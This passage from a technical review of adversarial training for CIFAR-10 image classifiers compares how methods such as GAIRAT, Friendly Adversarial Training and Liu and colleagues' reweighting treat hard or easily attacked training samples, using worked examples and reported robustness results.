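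The main experiment trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on the easiest, the hardest or a random set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with equal numbers from each class. Under PGD training at 8/255, the random set produced robust overfitting, but the easiest set did not. Networks trained on the hardest set learned to fit the training images but were almost useless on attacked test images. This damage grew with the perturbation budget, and longer training and other optimisers didn't help. Ordinary training still produced a usable classifier, even on the images that were hardest under ordinary training.

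Training only on the hardest images is an extreme case, and Liu and colleagues note that some of these images are ambiguous or mislabelled. In the 2021 preprint of the study, they therefore also followed a network trained on all 50,000 images, which they divided into ten groups by difficulty. The network fitted the easy groups first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hard groups while the error on attacked test images rose. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since other things also change late in training.

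They support the explanation with a theorem about linear classifiers. The data form several clusters, and a cluster is harder when its two classes lie closer together. After adversarial training on one cluster, the error under an L2 attack of size ε is a weighted average, over all clusters k, of

$$\Phi(r_k\, g - \varepsilon)$$

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a, r_k measures how far apart the classes are in cluster k, and g is larger when the training cluster was easier. Suppose r_k is 3, and g is 0.6 after training on hard samples and 0.9 after training on easy ones. Without an attack, the error rates are 3.6 and 0.3 per cent. At ε = 1, they are 21 and 4.5 per cent, so the choice of training samples matters much more. Liu and colleagues say that the gap always widens as the budget grows. By their own formula, though, the gap in this example is widest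 at ε = 2.25 and then narrows, as both models begin to fail on nearly everything.

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the estimated upper bound on how steeply a deep network's output can change with its input was 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest. Larger logits alone would raise this bound, which weakens the evidence.

Removing the hard images was not the best solution either. In the experiments in Liu and colleagues' preprint, adding harder images to the training set made models more robust, but only if training stopped before robust overfitting set in.

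### Giving hard samples less weight

Liu and colleagues kept the hard samples but weighted each sample in proportion to the probability of its true class after the attack, so the most attackable samples counted least. GAIRAT does the reverse. They tested the weighting in a fast form of adversarial training that reuses perturbations from earlier epochs. On CIFAR-10, it reached 46.2 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with a published 44.5 per cent for the same fast method with equal weights. Partly replacing each label with an average of the model's own past outputs raised accuracy to 51.2 per cent.

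Another experiment started with an adversarially trained model that had 52.0 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. Five epochs of standard adversarial training on extra images raised this to 55.5 per cent, and the sample-weighting method raised it to 57.0 on the same images. But that method also penalised differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, so it's unclear how much the sample weights contributed.

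The two sides differ less than they seem to, because cross-entropy already emphasises hard samples. The gradient pushes up the true class's logit with a strength of 1 − p_y, where p_y is the true class's probability, so the push is almost five times as strong at a probability of 0.05 as at 0.80. The table shows how the total push would be divided among three samples under each scheme. The samples survive 0, 5 and 10 attack steps. After the attack, their true classes have probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.80, and the closest rival classes have 0.85, 0.45 and 0.10. The calculation treats the sample weights as fixed during each update.

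| Weights | Misclassified sample | Borderline sample | Robust sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| GAIRAT | 75% | 25% | under 0.001% |
| Zeng and colleagues, α = 2 | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 11% | 52% | 37% |

Liu and colleagues' weights give the borderline sample the largest share of influence on training. Under their scheme, a sample's influence is proportional to p_y(1 − p_y), which is highest when p_y is 0.5. So although they describe their method as playing down hard samples, it emphasizes samples near the boundary more than equal weights do. Samples the model gets badly wrong lose the most influence.

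Samples that are hard by Liu and colleagues' measure are not necessarily attackable in Raina and Gales's sense, which compares the prediction after an attack with the model's original prediction. For example, a mislabelled image of a truck that the model confidently classifies as a truck has a high loss in every epoch, so it is hard by Liu and colleagues' measure. But it may take a large perturbation to change the model's prediction. GAIRAT gives the same image almost the maximum weight, because it counts as misclassified before any attack.

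### Smaller perturbations for attackable samples

Friendly Adversarial Training limits the attack on a sample instead of changing the sample's weight. It stops PGD as soon as the model misclassifies the sample, or a chosen number of steps later. One sample in the earlier linear example lies 0.10 from the boundary. With a budget of 0.25 and steps of 0.03, standard adversarial training moves it the full 0.25, far into the wrong class. Friendly Adversarial Training stops at 0.12, or at 0.21 if it allows three more steps. A sample 0.30 from the boundary moves 0.25 under either method, because no attack within the budget succeeds.

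In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' comparison, friendly adversarial training had 2.2 points higher clean accuracy than standard adversarial training at the best epochs, but was 5.1 points less robust under PGD+. At the last epoch the two were equally robust, but by then standard adversarial training had lost 5 points of robustness to overfitting.

Other methods give each sample its own budget. Ding and colleagues' MMA training uses the sample's current distance to the decision boundary as its budget, so the budget grows as training pushes the boundary away. Customized Adversarial Training (Cheng and colleagues, 2020) adapts both the budget and the label to the sample. Liu and colleagues found that an older method, instance-adaptive adversarial training, gave hard samples smaller budgets. When Zeng and colleagues reran this older method on CIFAR-10, it had higher clean accuracy than standard adversarial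 training (88.6 per cent compared with 82.0) but slightly lower accuracy under PGD (48.3 per cent compared with 49.3).

That would be a good trade for many developers, but PGD may overstate how robust these models are. In Kanai and colleagues' tests, MMA was among the methods that were less robust than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. The logit margin also predicted distance to the decision boundary unusually poorly for one MMA-trained model that Ngnawé and colleagues examined. Smaller budgets therefore seem mainly to improve clean accuracy, and testing whether they also preserve robustness requires a strong attack.

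### When emphasis helps and when it harms

Giving samples extra emphasis seems to help when the model classifies them correctly until someone attacks them. Hua and colleagues' MNIST experiment, in which attacks on these samples mattered most, fits this pattern, as do SOVR's results and the effect of Liu and colleagues' weights.

Giving more weight to the most attackable samples is more likely to do harm when they include samples the model already gets wrong, especially late in training and with large attack budgets. These samples can be hard for people too. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) trained a second network to choose the weights, and it gave high weights to cats and birds in unusual poses, many of them hard to identify even without an attack. Extra weight on attackable samples also does harm when it leaves easy samples with almost none, as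 in GAIRAT. Testing with standard PGD may not reveal either problem.

These conclusions come from comparing whole methods, which differ in more than how they weight samples. A cleaner test would keep the loss and the attack fixed, change only the weights of the misclassified, borderline and robust groups in turn, and measure each model with AutoAttack at its best epoch. Recent work has moved towards using hard samples more carefully instead of just raising or lowering their weight. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method benefits from hard samples while avoiding the harm they usually do.

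An attackability detector would probably add little to sample weighting. Training already attacks every sample, so recording how many attack steps each one survives and its margin after the attack takes almost no extra computation, and both measurements describe the current model. A detector that scores the clean image would have to be more useful than these measurements. The closest test of this comes from adversarial distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a robust "teacher" on attacked images. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) weights each image by the entropy of the teacher's output, so that overconfident outputs count less. On CIFAR-10, entropy measured on the attacked images produced more robust models than entropy measured on the clean ones.
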